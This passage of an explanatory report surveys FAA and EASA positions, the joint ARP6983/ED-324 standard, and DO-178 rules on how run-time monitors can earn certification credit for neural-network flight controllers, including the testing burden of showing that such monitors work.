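The FAA's roadmap of July 2024 is a strategy document with no legal force. For "learned" (frozen) systems, the FAA plans to build guidance from experience, starting with applications where a failure would do little harm. Until that guidance exists, it agrees on criteria with each applicant in project-specific papers. A manufacturer may collect data in service and retrain the network, but every new version must go through safety assurance before it flies. The FAA thought that internationally agreed methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029.

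The FAA's roadmap makes "learning" (adaptive) systems a "lower priority" but does not ban learning in operation. The FAA expected methods for these systems to stay at the earliest stage of research for more than three years, until after mid-2027. It suggests that these systems may need new regulations that require active performance monitoring or repeated certification.

The roadmap lists research questions for run-time assurance but sets no requirements. The questions are whether the designers built the monitor's model correctly, how confident a regulator can be that the backup is safe, and why the backup isn't the primary system if it guarantees safe performance.

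The last question is easy to answer for Simplex designs whose backup guarantees safety by doing less, such as stopping the car. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its backup must be able to fly it to a landing. If a conventional controller can do that in every condition, the network is worth using only if it performs better.

### Europe's position

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more detailed objectives in a concept paper on machine learning, now in its second issue. The paper is not a regulation, and EASA says it is neither definitive nor detailed guidance. But EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects, so applicants have good reason to follow it.

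The concept paper covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval, and excludes learning in operation. It also excludes reinforcement learning, even if training ends before service, and systems that act without full human oversight. EASA will initially refuse networks at the two most critical levels, A and B. It will accept networks trained without labelled examples only at level D.

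EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which the network may operate. This definition is the basis for monitoring the network's input data in service. The system must also record data for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigation. Where developers cannot fully explain or verify a network, EASA expects them to consider further measures against the remaining risk, and a run-time monitor is an obvious candidate.

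EASA then published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). In it, EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is a draft for comment and is not binding. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation period is three months and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

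According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related systems. On learning, the proposal is stricter than the Act, which allows high-risk systems to keep learning in service if their developers control the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The Act also names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but does not require a run-time monitor.

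### The joint industry standard

Both regulators are also relying on a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, from SAE, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics. Such a standard has no legal force of its own, but a regulator can accept it as a way to comply with the rules. In 2024 the FAA listed its publication date as "TBD" and described its subject as safety assurance for learned AI, so an adaptive network would fall outside it. The FAA's short description includes no requirement for run-time monitoring.

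No adaptive network is known to be certified for civil flight control. Jacklin wrote in 2008 that the FAA had approved no adaptive flight controllers except those with gain scheduling, and Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in 2016 that civil aviation had not used adaptive systems. Since then, the FAA has deferred the question and EASA has excluded such networks from its guidance, so neither has created a route to approval.

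### What credit a monitor can earn

DO-178 already has a rule about monitors, written for conventional software. If a monitor protects against a function's dangerous failures, developers may lower the function's software level to the one required for loss of the function. For example, a network whose wrong command could destroy the aircraft would need level A. If disengaging the network is only a minor nuisance because a conventional controller takes over, a suitable monitor could reduce the network's level to D.

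The monitor must meet three conditions in return. It must have the level of the worst failure it guards against, which here is level A. It must detect the faults it is meant to detect under all necessary conditions. No single failure may both cause the danger and disable the monitor.

EASA's concept paper restricts this credit by forbidding any reduction of level for items inside an "AI/ML constituent". The constituent consists of the network and the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, so a range check built into that output software would get no credit. The restriction does not mention monitors in a separate conventional subsystem, to which the existing rules for aircraft systems apply. A designer might therefore still use such a monitor to justify a lower level for the whole constituent. Because EASA initially refuses levels A and B, that reduction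 could determine whether a frozen network is eligible at all.

A monitor that itself contains a neural network is harder to get approved. The detector that Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal trained to recognise dangerous runway images would need the assurance level that corresponds to the failure it prevents. If that level is A or B, EASA will not initially accept the detector.

The condition on fault detection limits the credit further. The F-15's floating limiter could earn credit against hardovers, but developers would need another safeguard against slowly growing commands. Jacklin notes that certification often calls for failure rates below 10⁻⁹, usually per hour of flight. If a network gave a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, the monitor could miss no more than one in a million of those commands. To show this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would have to inject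 about three million representative faults without the monitor missing any. NASA used 40 hardovers for a 20-second manoeuvre, so this would take 75,000 such manoeuvres. Proof is more practical, but only for simple monitors.

For an adaptive network meant to rescue a damaged aircraft, the rule may not allow a lower assurance level, because that level depends on how serious it is to lose the network. Losing it is harmless in an undamaged aircraft, but if the conventional controller cannot fly the damaged one, disengaging the network could be catastrophic. The network itself would then need a high level of assurance, however good the monitor was.
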